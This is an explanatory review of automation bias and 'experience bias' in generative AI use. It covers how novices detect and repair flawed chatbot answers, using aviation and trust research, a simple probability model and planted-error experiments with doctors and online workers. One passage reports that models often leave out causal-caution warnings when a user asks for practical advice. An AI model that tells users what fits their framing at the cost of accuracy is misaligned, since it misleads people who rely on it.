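# Automation bias and experience bias in the use of generative AI, and their effect on how novices refine prompts

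## What the two biases are and how they are said to affect prompting

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or other material in response to a request. The request, called a prompt, is a question or instruction, usually typed in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made this way of working familiar. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 46% of US workers used general-purpose AI by mid-2025, up from 30% in December 2024.

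Getting a good answer from generative AI often takes several prompts, because the first answer may be wrong, vague or address the wrong problem, and the user then has to explain what should change. Two ideas from different fields suggest why people, especially beginners, may be bad at this. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Experience bias is the advantage experienced people have in judging AI output and asking for what they need, which leaves beginners less able to improve their prompts.

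### Refinement as a loop

Prompt refinement means changing a prompt, or adding a follow-up, in response to what the last output got wrong or left out. One participant in *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025), a study of everyday ChatGPT use, said, "Sometimes I have to refine my prompts multiple times". Participants split large requests into smaller questions, told the chatbot to act in a particular role, or added constraints. This often improved the final answer but took some time and mental effort. It also required users to judge the previous answer and find something wrong or missing.

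Suppose a salaried employee in the United States works from home three days a week and asks a chatbot whether she can deduct her home office from her federal income tax. The chatbot says she can and explains a simplified method, which allows $5 for each square foot of office, up to 300 square feet. The answer is fluent and the figures are real, but it is wrong for her because the deduction is for the self-employed, and federal law has not allowed it to ordinary employees since 2018. She doesn't notice the error, so she tells the chatbot that her study measures 120 square feet and asks how much she can claim and on which form. The chatbot calculates $600. An accountant who gets the same first answer notices that it leaves out the self-employment condition. The accountant's next prompt explains that the taxpayer is an employee with no business of her own and asks whether the deduction still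 applies.

Both people followed up, so a researcher who only counted prompts would score them equally. But the employee built on the mistake in her second prompt, while the accountant exposed it. The accountant might well have avoided the problem by stating the taxpayer's employment status in the first question. The employee left it out because she didn't know it mattered.

### Automation bias

The idea of automation bias came from aviation research in the 1990s, when psychologists worried about how cockpit computers affected pilots' attention. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, used the term for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice from a machine, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag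 it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both in a simulated flight task. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. On average, they still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

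Relying on the aid still helped on balance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for those without it. Yet they underrated it, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. Their general doubt did not stop them from following it when it was wrong.

Mosier and colleagues found the same failing beyond students, in pilots of computerised aircraft, who tended afterwards to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, also reviews the related problem of complacency, in which people monitor an automated system poorly because other tasks compete for their attention. Complacency affected both naive and expert participants, and simple practice did not overcome it.

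The idea of a commission error applies easily to chatbot use, and the employee who claims her $600 makes one. The idea of an omission error is harder to apply because chatbots, unlike cockpit aids, are mostly not designed to raise alarms. A rough equivalent is missing something the answer leaves out, such as the question about employment status that the chatbot never asked. A closer match is the programmer who asks a chatbot to review some code and misses a bug because the review did not mention it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Automation bias produces over-reliance, meaning that people accept AI output when it is wrong. Accepting a correct answer unchecked does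 not count as over-reliance, even if the habit behind it is the same.

### Where "experience bias" comes from

"Experience bias" has much less scholarship behind it than automation bias. Vepsäläinen and Juntunen (2025), in *Perspectives and potential issues in using artificial intelligence for computer science education*, list it with automation bias and social bias as one of the most critical biases to acknowledge when using AI. Their paper is an informal literature survey based on topical searches of three scholarly websites, and they say they probably missed good articles. They credit the idea to *Large language models and the problem of rhetorical debt* (2025), an article in *AI & Society* by Marit MacArthur, who teaches writing at the University of California, Davis.

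They also define experience bias in two different ways. In a footnote, they write that experienced people are "in a better spot to judge AI output", and that this makes it difficult for beginners to refine their prompts. In the later section on biases, the advantage is that people with prior experience are better at making the precise and nuanced requests that effective use depends on. The two abilities often go together, as they do in the accountant, but a person can have one without the other. A tax lawyer who has never used a chatbot may spot the error at once and then write a muddled follow-up, while a practised user may write a clear, detailed prompt on a subject where she could not tell a good answer from a bad one.

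Read literally, the footnote's argument is also incomplete. The accountant's skill has no effect on the employee's prompts, so it can't explain why the employee finds them hard to refine. The argument needs a further premise, namely that refining a prompt depends on judging the last answer and that beginners judge badly. The beginners' own weakness then explains the difficulty, and the comparison with experienced people only shows how large that weakness is.

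It is unclear how much of this is MacArthur's own view, because Vepsäläinen and Juntunen cite her for both definitions without quoting her, and neither bias appears in the abstract of her article. There she argues that the terms "training data" and "prompt engineering" conceal humanities expertise. Her position on prompting is clearer in a book chapter from the following year, *Commercial Generative AI Is a Good Idea for Teaching Writing!* (MacArthur, 2026), whose title states the opinion she means to refute. In it, she argues that prompt engineering is really writing, and that the writer has to spell out the audience, purpose and circumstances because a chatbot has no place in the physical and social world and cannot guess them. The employee's job status is one such circumstance.

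According to MacArthur, a student "does not know what she does not know", so she may struggle to imagine what to ask and to judge whether the reply is accurate and relevant, whereas a teacher can do both. The chapter therefore contains both of the survey's meanings without using the label, but offers little evidence for them. The only classroom case MacArthur describes is a 2023 programming course at Davis that allowed ChatGPT for homework but not in exams. An unusual number of students did badly in the exams, and the instructors blamed over-reliance. They may be right, but her account includes no comparison group and no record of what the students typed.

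The education professor Mark Warschauer made this argument before it had a name. In Campus Technology's 2023 podcast *AI and the Future of Writing Instruction*, he pointed to a contradiction in AI-assisted writing: the people who write best with AI will be those who can write best without it, because writing well with AI requires good prompts.

### A confusing name, and the curse of expertise

Experience bias is not an established concept in psychology. Psychologists ordinarily use "bias" to mean a systematic error of judgement, and automation bias fits that description. Experience bias refers to an advantage rather than an error, so "experience gap" would be a better name.

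Psychologists use the similar phrase "expertise bias" for something close to the opposite. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) use it to mean that people who know something overestimate how many others know it too. In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what share of people who had not studied the questions would get each one right. They did this three times. As the students learned the answers, their estimates moved further from the true figures, and they became worse at telling easy questions from hard ones. Tullis and Feder's explanation is that people can tell a question is hard from the effort of searching for the answer, and the students lost this clue once they had studied the answers.

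MacArthur draws on a related idea, the "curse of expertise", which she takes from a 1999 article by Pamela Hinds. She uses it to argue that experts forget how they acquired their skills and so teach novices badly. Her example is OpenAI's guide for students, which advises them to "delegate citation grunt work" and to develop their ideas through Socratic dialogue. She thinks many students would struggle to apply this advice. According to the training company OpenSesame, Hinds's experiment asked people to predict how long beginners would need to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail. The more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. MacArthur extends the result, since the experiment tested predictions of learning time and not how well experts teach.

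The extension is still useful because it suggests how expert knowledge could make things harder for beginners. Experts write much of the advice on prompting. A tip such as "if the answer is inaccurate, ask for a correction" looks helpful to an expert who can recognize an inaccurate answer, but the employee with the home office can't act on it because they can't tell whether the answer is inaccurate.

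### Experience of what?

Vepsäläinen and Juntunen say that people with prior experience have the advantage, but the remedy they report from MacArthur is expertise in a subject. At least three things are involved here. Domain expertise is knowledge of what the output is about, such as medicine, law or programming. AI-use experience is practice with AI tools, whatever the subject. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, which researchers usually measure with a test or a self-rating; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more loosely, as the competence to use AI tools effectively and to good purpose.

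Practice with generative AI does not guarantee an understanding of it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment, participants predicted the choices an AI model would make in problems about waiting for money, taking risks and sharing. Heavy users, paying subscribers and people who had used that particular model predicted no better than others, and the estimates were precise enough to make a sizeable advantage unlikely. Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of how well someone knows a model's behaviour. The experiment does not show that practice is useless for prompting, because predicting a model's choices is a different task from catching its factual errors.

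In *The GenAI and Expertise Paradox*, Mishra (2025) sorts users into four groups by their domain expertise and their knowledge of AI. Domain experts who are new to AI start from a workable position because they can assess the answers and learn the tool as they learned others. People who understand AI but not the subject may know enough to worry about an answer but be unable to correct it. Faced with the home-office answer, such a user might ask the chatbot whether it is sure, but could not tell whether the second answer was better than the first. People with both kinds of knowledge get the most reliable results and put in the most effort. Those with neither are the most exposed, and Mishra, who writes about education, puts most learners in this group.

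The scheme is reasoning supported by one survey of knowledge workers, which did not test their prompts. But it shows why the word "novice" should be used carefully. A first-year accounting student who chats with an AI model every day is a novice in the domain, while a partner in an accountancy firm who opens one for the first time is a novice in AI use. If the footnote is right, the student should have more trouble judging a tax answer, but if what matters is making precise requests, the partner might have more trouble.

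### The claim as a chain

Together, the two biases are said to make novices notice fewer of the flaws in AI output, so that they revise their prompts less, or in the wrong direction, and therefore learn less about prompting.

Two measures help to distinguish the links. The detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that a user recognises as flawed, and the repair rate is the share of recognised flaws that the user's next prompt removes. In an invented example, an accountant and a beginner each receive 100 flawed answers and check 60 of them. The accountant recognises 48 flaws and repairs 43, while the beginner recognises 18 and repairs nine. If the beginner checked all 100 answers with the same skill, they would recognise 30 flaws and repair 15, leaving 85 answers flawed. Automation bias mostly reduces the number of answers a person checks, although it can also lead them to dismiss a flaw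 they have half noticed. Lack of experience reduces the share of flaws they recognise and repair when they do check. If the real figures are similar, persuading novices to be more careful will help only a little.

Each of the three links could fail. Experts may miss flaws they could have recognized because they don't check the answer, as the findings on pilots and on complacency suggest sometimes happens. Some flaws are obvious even to beginners. When a program crashes, a beginner can see that something is wrong, though the crash doesn't show them what to ask for next. A chatbot can avoid the employee's problem altogether by asking about employment status before it answers. The link to learning is the least direct. It assumes that a person who mistakes a bad answer for a good one also thinks the prompt was good, and so has no reason to write the next one differently.

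Even so, novices often improve the most when they work with AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, describes a customer-support operation where the least skilled agents resolved 30% more issues per hour with AI, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. The review also describes a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'. On a later task without AI, the advantage was concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no average gain. Patent drafting and prompting are different skills, so this result cannot establish that the same is true of prompting, but it shows that AI can improve beginners' work without making them more skilled.

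## Theories of why people accept AI output and why revision depends on judgement

Skitka's students could have caught the aid's mistakes by looking at the gauges. There are three main explanations for why people in this position still rely on a machine. They may be attending to something else, they may trust the machine more than themselves, or checking may take more effort than it seems to be worth.

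### Attention, trust and the cost of checking

According to the attention explanation, an aid that announces events lets a student look at the gauges less and steer better, because the joystick needs constant small corrections while the gauges only occasionally show anything important. This does no harm until the aid misses an event while the student is looking elsewhere. Researchers had usually treated such complacency separately from automation bias, which they saw as a faulty decision-making shortcut. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias also depends on attention, so following wrong advice and overlooking unannounced events partly share a cause. They also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

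Competition for attention is a less convincing explanation when someone is using a chatbot and has no other task. Most research on automation bias involves several tasks at once, but researchers have also found the bias in people doing only one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists using AI, mentions the difficulty of verifying the machine's output as a possible reason.

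John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in doing the job themselves, and hand the job over when trust is greater. Lee tested this in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), using a simulated pasteurisation plant where operators chose between manual control and three automatic controllers. Their ratings of trust and self-confidence, together with each person's general leaning for or against automation, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in their use of the controllers. A fault affected trust for several trials afterwards. Operators monitored the automation more often when they did not trust it, which suggests how trust could lead to missed errors.

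In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the machine can do. One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in.

Overtrust cannot fully explain why people accept AI output, since Skitka's students underrated their aid and followed it anyway. Self-confidence may matter more. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of AI-assisted chess in which people's self-confidence predicted how much they relied on the AI, while their confidence in the AI did not. If self-confidence does matter more, novices rely on AI largely because they have little confidence in their own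 judgement. A little knowledge of AI could still be worse than none, if it raises people's trust in AI faster than their skill in using it.

But confidence does not reliably reflect ability. Tankelevitch and colleagues also cite a logical reasoning study in which poor performers overrated themselves and relied on AI too little. In Rosbach's study, pathologists who were more experienced, or more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident when working with it relied on it more. The AI's advice may have produced some of that confidence.

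One explanation is that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the loss that checking is likely to prevent. The expected benefit of a check is the chance that the answer is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the check catches the mistake and by the loss the mistake would cause. Suppose that one answer in ten is wrong and an unnoticed mistake takes two hours to fix. An accountant who needs two minutes to check a tax answer and catches 80% of mistakes saves an average of 9.6 minutes of corrections per check. The employee with the home office needs 20 minutes and catches 30%, so each check saves her only 3.6 minutes of corrections. She loses time by checking, even though she is more likely than the accountant to be misled.

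On these invented figures, the employee isn't careless to accept the answer. She would be mistaken to underestimate the chance of an error or the harm it would do, and a wrong tax return can do more harm than the loss of two hours. There is also some evidence that people lower their standards as a task takes more effort. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe research by Ackerman in which the longer people spent on reasoning problems, the less sure they needed to be of an answer to accept it, even when they could say "I don't know".

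These explanations overlap, since attention is part of the effort of checking, but they suggest different remedies. If people accept AI output because their attention is divided, they need fewer competing tasks. If they accept it because they trust the AI, they need to know when it fails, and if checking takes too much effort, they need an easier way to check.

### What generative AI adds

A chatbot user usually has no gauges to check an answer against, so the employee with the tax answer has to leave the conversation, find the official rule and understand it. She also has more to check than a pilot who receives a short instruction. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, describe this as a shift from producing work to evaluating it. People who write something themselves know why each part is there, so they have some idea where a mistake might be. Programmers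 who debugged AI-written code said they had lost this intuition. Some skimmed the code for familiar keywords and structures, which Simkute and colleagues report was especially common among the less experienced.

Fluent prose may also make people overconfident. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency", and people often treat it as a sign that the information is true. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged an answer more likely to be correct because it appeared sooner after the question. In other experiments, faster online searches made people more confident that they would remember what they found. A chatbot that produces a polished page in seconds could similarly raise readers' confidence in the page and in their own ability to judge it. Tankelevitch and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and called for research on it, because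 the experiments they cited did not involve generative AI.

A confident tone makes the problem worse because it stays the same when the content is wrong. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (Passerini, Gema and colleagues, 2025) describes the paradox that "one must already possess the correct answer" to be sure of not being misled. This is a little too strong. The accountant does not need to know whether this particular taxpayer can claim, only that the answer depends on self-employment. People can also run a program or look up a source without knowing the result in advance. But each of these checks requires some knowledge of what would count as a failure.

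Older automation did one job, so users' experience with it was all with that job. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for how far people's trust differs between a machine's functions. Chatbots make it difficult for people to vary their trust in this way. Okumura (2026) points out in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* that they give advice on many subjects in one consistent voice, which leaves users who can't check a particular subject with little basis for judging the advice. Someone who has had good recipes and emails from a chatbot for a year may trust it as much on a question about tax.

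Finally, errors become rarer as models improve. If 40% of answers are wrong, a careful reader finds a mistake every two or three answers, but if 4% are wrong, she finds one in every 25. Her trust grows in the meantime, and Lee's operators monitored less when they trusted more. People who weigh the effort of checking against its benefit would also check less, since each check now catches a tenth as many errors on average. Still, a user who accepts everything from the better model gets 4% wrong answers, far fewer than most people could achieve by checking the worse one. Rarer errors become a problem mainly if they lead people to hand over more important work, or if the remaining errors do more damage.

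### Why it is hard to say what should change

Tankelevitch and colleagues explain the difficulty of prompting through metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. They compare the user to a manager delegating work, who has to know what she wants, divide it into tasks she can explain, judge what comes back and change the plan if necessary. People who do a job themselves can leave much of this unspoken, including the tone that suits a senior colleague.

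Deciding what to do after a poor answer is harder, because the answer could have several causes. The prompt may have been unclear, the model may be bad at this kind of task, or the answer may have been poor by chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Rewriting the prompt helps in the first case and running it again helps in the last, but neither will do much if the task is beyond the model. The user rarely gets a direct sign of which cause applies. Changing one part of a prompt may also disturb a part of the answer that was already good, so a single attempt is weak evidence about what worked.

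Tankelevitch and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which confidence can be accurate. Someone who correctly believes that 40% of a chatbot's answers are wrong has good calibration. If she can also tell which answers are wrong, she has good resolution. A general warning that AI makes mistakes can improve her calibration but not her resolution.

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) places the difficulty earlier, before the user has typed anything. Software designers have long worried about two gulfs described by the psychologist Donald Norman: the gulf of execution, between what a user wants to do and the actions the system offers, and the gulf of evaluation, between what the system shows and what the user can understand of it. Buttons and menus in ordinary software show what is possible, but a blank chat box accepts any request, so the user has to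 imagine what the model could produce and then describe it. The paper uses the term "gulf of envisioning" for the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that would get a good result.

Subramonyam and colleagues divide the problem into three gaps. In the capability gap, the user does not know how to define the task so that the model can do it. Cutting two pages to one, for example, involves many choices about what to keep, which a human writer makes while cutting. The instruction gap is the difficulty of putting intentions into words, especially when a small change of wording can produce a very different answer. The intentionality gap matters most for revision. Someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" has skipped the planning that writing a toast would involve. She never decided what she wanted, so she has no standard of her own to judge the result by and may find it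 acceptable. The researchers suggest that people with vague intentions may also fixate more on the first draft, polishing it when they should ask for something different.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core problem, and calls both for interfaces that make models easier to guide and for models that understand users better. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) worked on the interface with *DimSteer*, a system that generates several answers to a prompt, finds the main ways in which their style varies, and offers these as sliders. Sixteen people used it and generally found the suggested changes useful, but 15 of them disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. The study is small and relies on self-reports, but it suggests that people can recognise an improvement they could not have specified,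 so how much they notice depends partly on what the interface shows them.

Style is a favourable case, however, because the writer is the authority on what she likes. If the employee saw two conflicting tax answers side by side, she would notice a problem but would not know which answer was right. More planning would not have fixed her first prompt either, because she already knew that she wanted to find out whether she could claim the deduction. She lacked a fact about tax law, which neither metacognition nor a clear intention can supply.

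### A simple model of detection and repair

A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates how much depends on judgement. A first draft is flawed with probability *e*. The user notices the flaw in a flawed draft with probability *d*, and she never rejects a good draft. If she sees no flaw, she accepts the draft. Otherwise she writes another prompt, which repairs the draft with probability *r*. If the draft is still flawed, the process repeats, with no limit on the number of rounds.

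Let *A* be the probability that a user with a flawed draft eventually accepts a flawed one. She may miss the flaw now, with probability 1 − *d*. Or she may notice it and fail to repair it, with probability *d*(1 − *r*), and then face the same risk *A* again. Therefore:

*A* = (1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *r*)*A*

Solving for *A* gives (1 − *d*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *r*)). Only a share *e* of first drafts are flawed, so the probability of a flawed result is:

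*e*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *r*))

Suppose that 40% of first drafts are flawed, that each follow-up prompt fixes a recognised flaw half the time, and that users keep revising until they see no flaw. A novice in the subject who recognises 30% of flawed drafts at each check ends up with a flawed result in 0.4 × 0.7 / 0.85, or 33%, of cases. For an expert who recognises 80%, the figure is 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.6, or 13%. Their follow-ups are equally effective, so the whole difference comes from detection.

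Suppose the novice takes a course on follow-up prompts and her repair rate rises to 0.9. The share of her results that are flawed would fall only from 33% to 29%. Even perfect repair would leave it at 28%, because she accepts 70% of flawed drafts without writing a second prompt. Raising her detection rate from 30% to 46% would help as much as the course. The same course would take the expert from 13% to 9%, a much larger proportional improvement.

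Advice about the first prompt, by contrast, reduces *e*. If the novice learned to state her circumstances at the start and only 30% of her first drafts were flawed, 25% of her final results would be flawed, which is better than perfect repair could achieve. So the model gives no reason to dismiss prompting tips in general.

The model represents automation bias as fewer checks. If both users check only 60% of drafts, the novice's detection rate falls to 18% and the expert's to 48%. The novice's share of flawed results rises by three percentage points and the expert's by 14. Automation bias does more harm to the expert here because the expert's checks prevented more flawed results.

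The table shows the share of results that end up flawed when one feature of the model changes at a time.

| Change | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 33% | 13% |
| Repair rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 29% | 9% |
| 30% of first drafts are flawed, instead of 40% | 25% | 10% |
| User checks only 60% of drafts | 36% | 27% |
| User stops after one follow-up | 34% | 24% |
| User always rechecks a flaw she has already noticed | 28% | 8% |
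| Model corrects half of its flawed drafts first | 16% | 7% |

### How far the assumptions hold

The formula unrealistically assumes that the user looks at every draft afresh, so she can notice a flaw, fail to repair it and then overlook it in the next draft. People usually remember what they complained about. If the user always rechecks a flaw she has noticed, and never gives up, she will eventually remove it. The share of flawed results is then *e*(1 − *d*). A better repair rate saves her time but doesn't change this share, which strengthens the case for improving detection.

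People do give up, though. If both users stop after one follow-up and accept the draft they have, the novice's result barely changes, because she seldom gets that far. The expert's share of flawed results nearly doubles, to 24%. But the expert often knows that the second draft is still bad and can discard it and do the work by hand, which would lower the figure to 11%. A novice in the subject may not be able to do this.

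False alarms matter because a needless revision can spoil a good answer. Suppose 40% of first drafts are flawed and the novice, who cannot tell good drafts from bad, questions 30% of each. Half of her follow-ups to bad drafts repair them, while 30% of her follow-ups to good drafts introduce a flaw. About 39% of her final results are flawed, compared with 40% if she had never followed up. Telling people to be more suspicious therefore won't help much unless it also makes them better at telling good drafts from bad. Experts' revisions can also add errors, and a new error may be harder to see than the one it replaced.

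Models that catch their own mistakes could reduce flawed results the most. If a model corrected half of its flawed drafts before showing them, the share of the novice's results that are flawed would fall from 33% to 16%. The remaining flaws would probably be subtler, but even if she also caught them half as often, the share would be 18%, which is lower than she could reach by improving her follow-up prompts.

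Okumura's experiment suggests that models can correct themselves but do not always do so unasked. Okumura gave four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence did not show that one caused the other. Between 91.7% and 100% of answers included a warning about this when the prompt called for academic scrutiny, but only 6.7% to 18.3% did when it called for practical advice. A follow-up prompt to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored the warning in 71.4% to 100% of cases.

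That follow-up specifies the kind of mistake to look for, so a user would think to send it only if they already suspected a causal error. A company could have its software send it automatically, and Okumura proposes a similar setup where one AI agent makes proposals and another audits their causal claims. But caution was the right response in all six scenarios, so the experiment cannot show how often the follow-up would make a model express doubt about sound advice.

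## Experiments that plant errors in AI advice

To measure how often people notice wrong AI advice, researchers have to know which advice is wrong, and they rarely know this in everyday chatbot use. In a planted-error experiment, they choose tasks with known answers, supply wrong advice on some of them, and randomly assign people to groups that see different advice. Without random assignment, the people who relied on the AI might be less skilled or less patient than those who didn't.

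Some experiments give the control group no advice, which shows whether wrong advice leaves people worse off than they would be alone. Others give it correct advice, which shows how much the quality of the advice matters. Researchers then measure how often people follow the wrong advice or how accurate their final answers are. Some also record people's confidence, or what they would pay to use the AI.

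### Judgements that wrong advice overturns

Final accuracy reflects both the good and the harm that advice does. To separate them, some researchers ask people to judge a case before and after seeing the advice. In a negative consultation, someone changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice.

Suppose a doctor classifies 100 scans alone and gets 70 right. She then sees AI advice that is right for 80 scans and wrong for 20, and she can change her answers.

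| Her first judgement | AI advice | Scans | Right after she sees the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 80 |

The AI helped raise her accuracy from 70% to 80%, but it also led her to change eight correct judgements to wrong ones. A colleague who starts with the same 70 might accept the right advice on only 11 scans, abandon a correct judgement once, and also finish with 80. Their raw accuracy is the same, although she is far more prone to automation bias. Counting all the errors on scans with wrong advice doesn't isolate the bias either, because the doctor in the table had already made six of her 14 errors before she saw any advice.

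The rate depends on the denominator. Eight negative consultations are 8% of all scans, 40% of scans with wrong advice, and 57% of scans where wrong advice could have changed a correct judgement.

Rosbach and colleagues used this measure with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI predictions. The AI improved their estimates overall, but the rate of negative consultations was 7%, within the 6% to 11% range found in earlier medical studies. Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some of the 7% may be unrelated to AI, because experts sometimes give different estimates when they see the same image again two weeks later. The study had no comparison group that judged the images twice without AI, so it can't show how often this happened.

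People can follow incorrect advice much more often when it looks well supported. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 736 answers that 46 physicians gave with and without a language model's help. With help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians judged that a source cited by the model supported its answer, they adopted correct recommendations 77% of the time, up from 34% without such a source. But they resisted incorrect ones only 35% of the time, down from 92%. Some physicians may have judged the sources generously because the answer had already convinced them.

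Asking participants for a first judgement before they see the AI's advice may also weaken the bias that researchers want to measure. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article on medical AI, describes research in which people who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more. Many experiments skip the first judgement and compare groups instead.

### Doctors with flawed recommendations

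*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to prompt them and evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o available alongside their usual resources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The doctors could ignore the recommendations, and about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

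*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the trial's public registration, describes a score that covered the final diagnosis and also gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The groups differed by 18.3 percentage points in how often they chose the right top diagnosis.

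These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the whole loss came from those three, it averaged about 28 points per flawed case, which is a large effect for doctors whose training had warned them about this problem.

But the trial does not show how much of the loss was automation bias, because it had no group without AI. Suppose doctors working alone would score 60% on a case and correct advice would raise this to 90%. Doctors who ignored wrong advice would still score 60%, so the two groups would differ by 30 points even if the wrong advice never led a doctor to abandon a right answer. Some of the measured gap surely comes from doctors who followed bad advice, but the rest could come from doctors who missed out on good advice.

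### When people can say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that do include groups without AI. The researchers asked a total of 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text seldom mentions, so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

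In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. In a repeat with stored answers, which ruled out technical failures, the rates were 44% and 3%. The later experiments added stakes for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the second and third experiments, people chose whether to ask the AI, while in the fourth its answer appeared automatically.

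| Experiment | Stakes | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have overturned some answers they would otherwise have got right. Without stakes, it must have overturned at least 17 to 20 correct answers in every 100. This minimum is inferred, because nobody recorded people's first judgements. Yet people were more confident with AI. In the second experiment, those without stakes rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

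With money at stake, people did a little better. They asked the AI about fewer questions (4.53 of the six, compared with 5.27 in the third experiment), and more of their answers were right. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI, so they would lose more money under the fourth experiment's payment rule, an average of about 39 cents over the six questions compared with about 4 cents for people without AI.

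Following the advice could still have been sensible delegation, even though the advice was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it could not, but participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had chosen questions the model would fail, and a person whose chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to believe it about a turtle. When the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were frequently correct on five, but all of them failed the one about the car that a character drives in an Italian comedy. The experiments provide little evidence of how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, but they do show that people with an AI answer in front of them rarely say "I don't know", even on questions where many would otherwise have admitted ignorance.

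### Checking an AI's figures

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people checking an AI's work reject what is wrong and keep what is right. The experiment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, involved 2,784 online workers in the United States. They saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the wrong figures by hand, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same task.

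The researchers varied three things at random. Some workers who rejected a figure had to type in the right one, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the workers were told that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of 75 pence. The researchers then scored everyone on the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

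Having to supply the right figure made workers reject fewer of the AI's figures. They missed more errors, as the effort explanation predicts, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but there was no clear difference after adjusting for other factors. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because few workers expected to win it or because workers were already doing their best.

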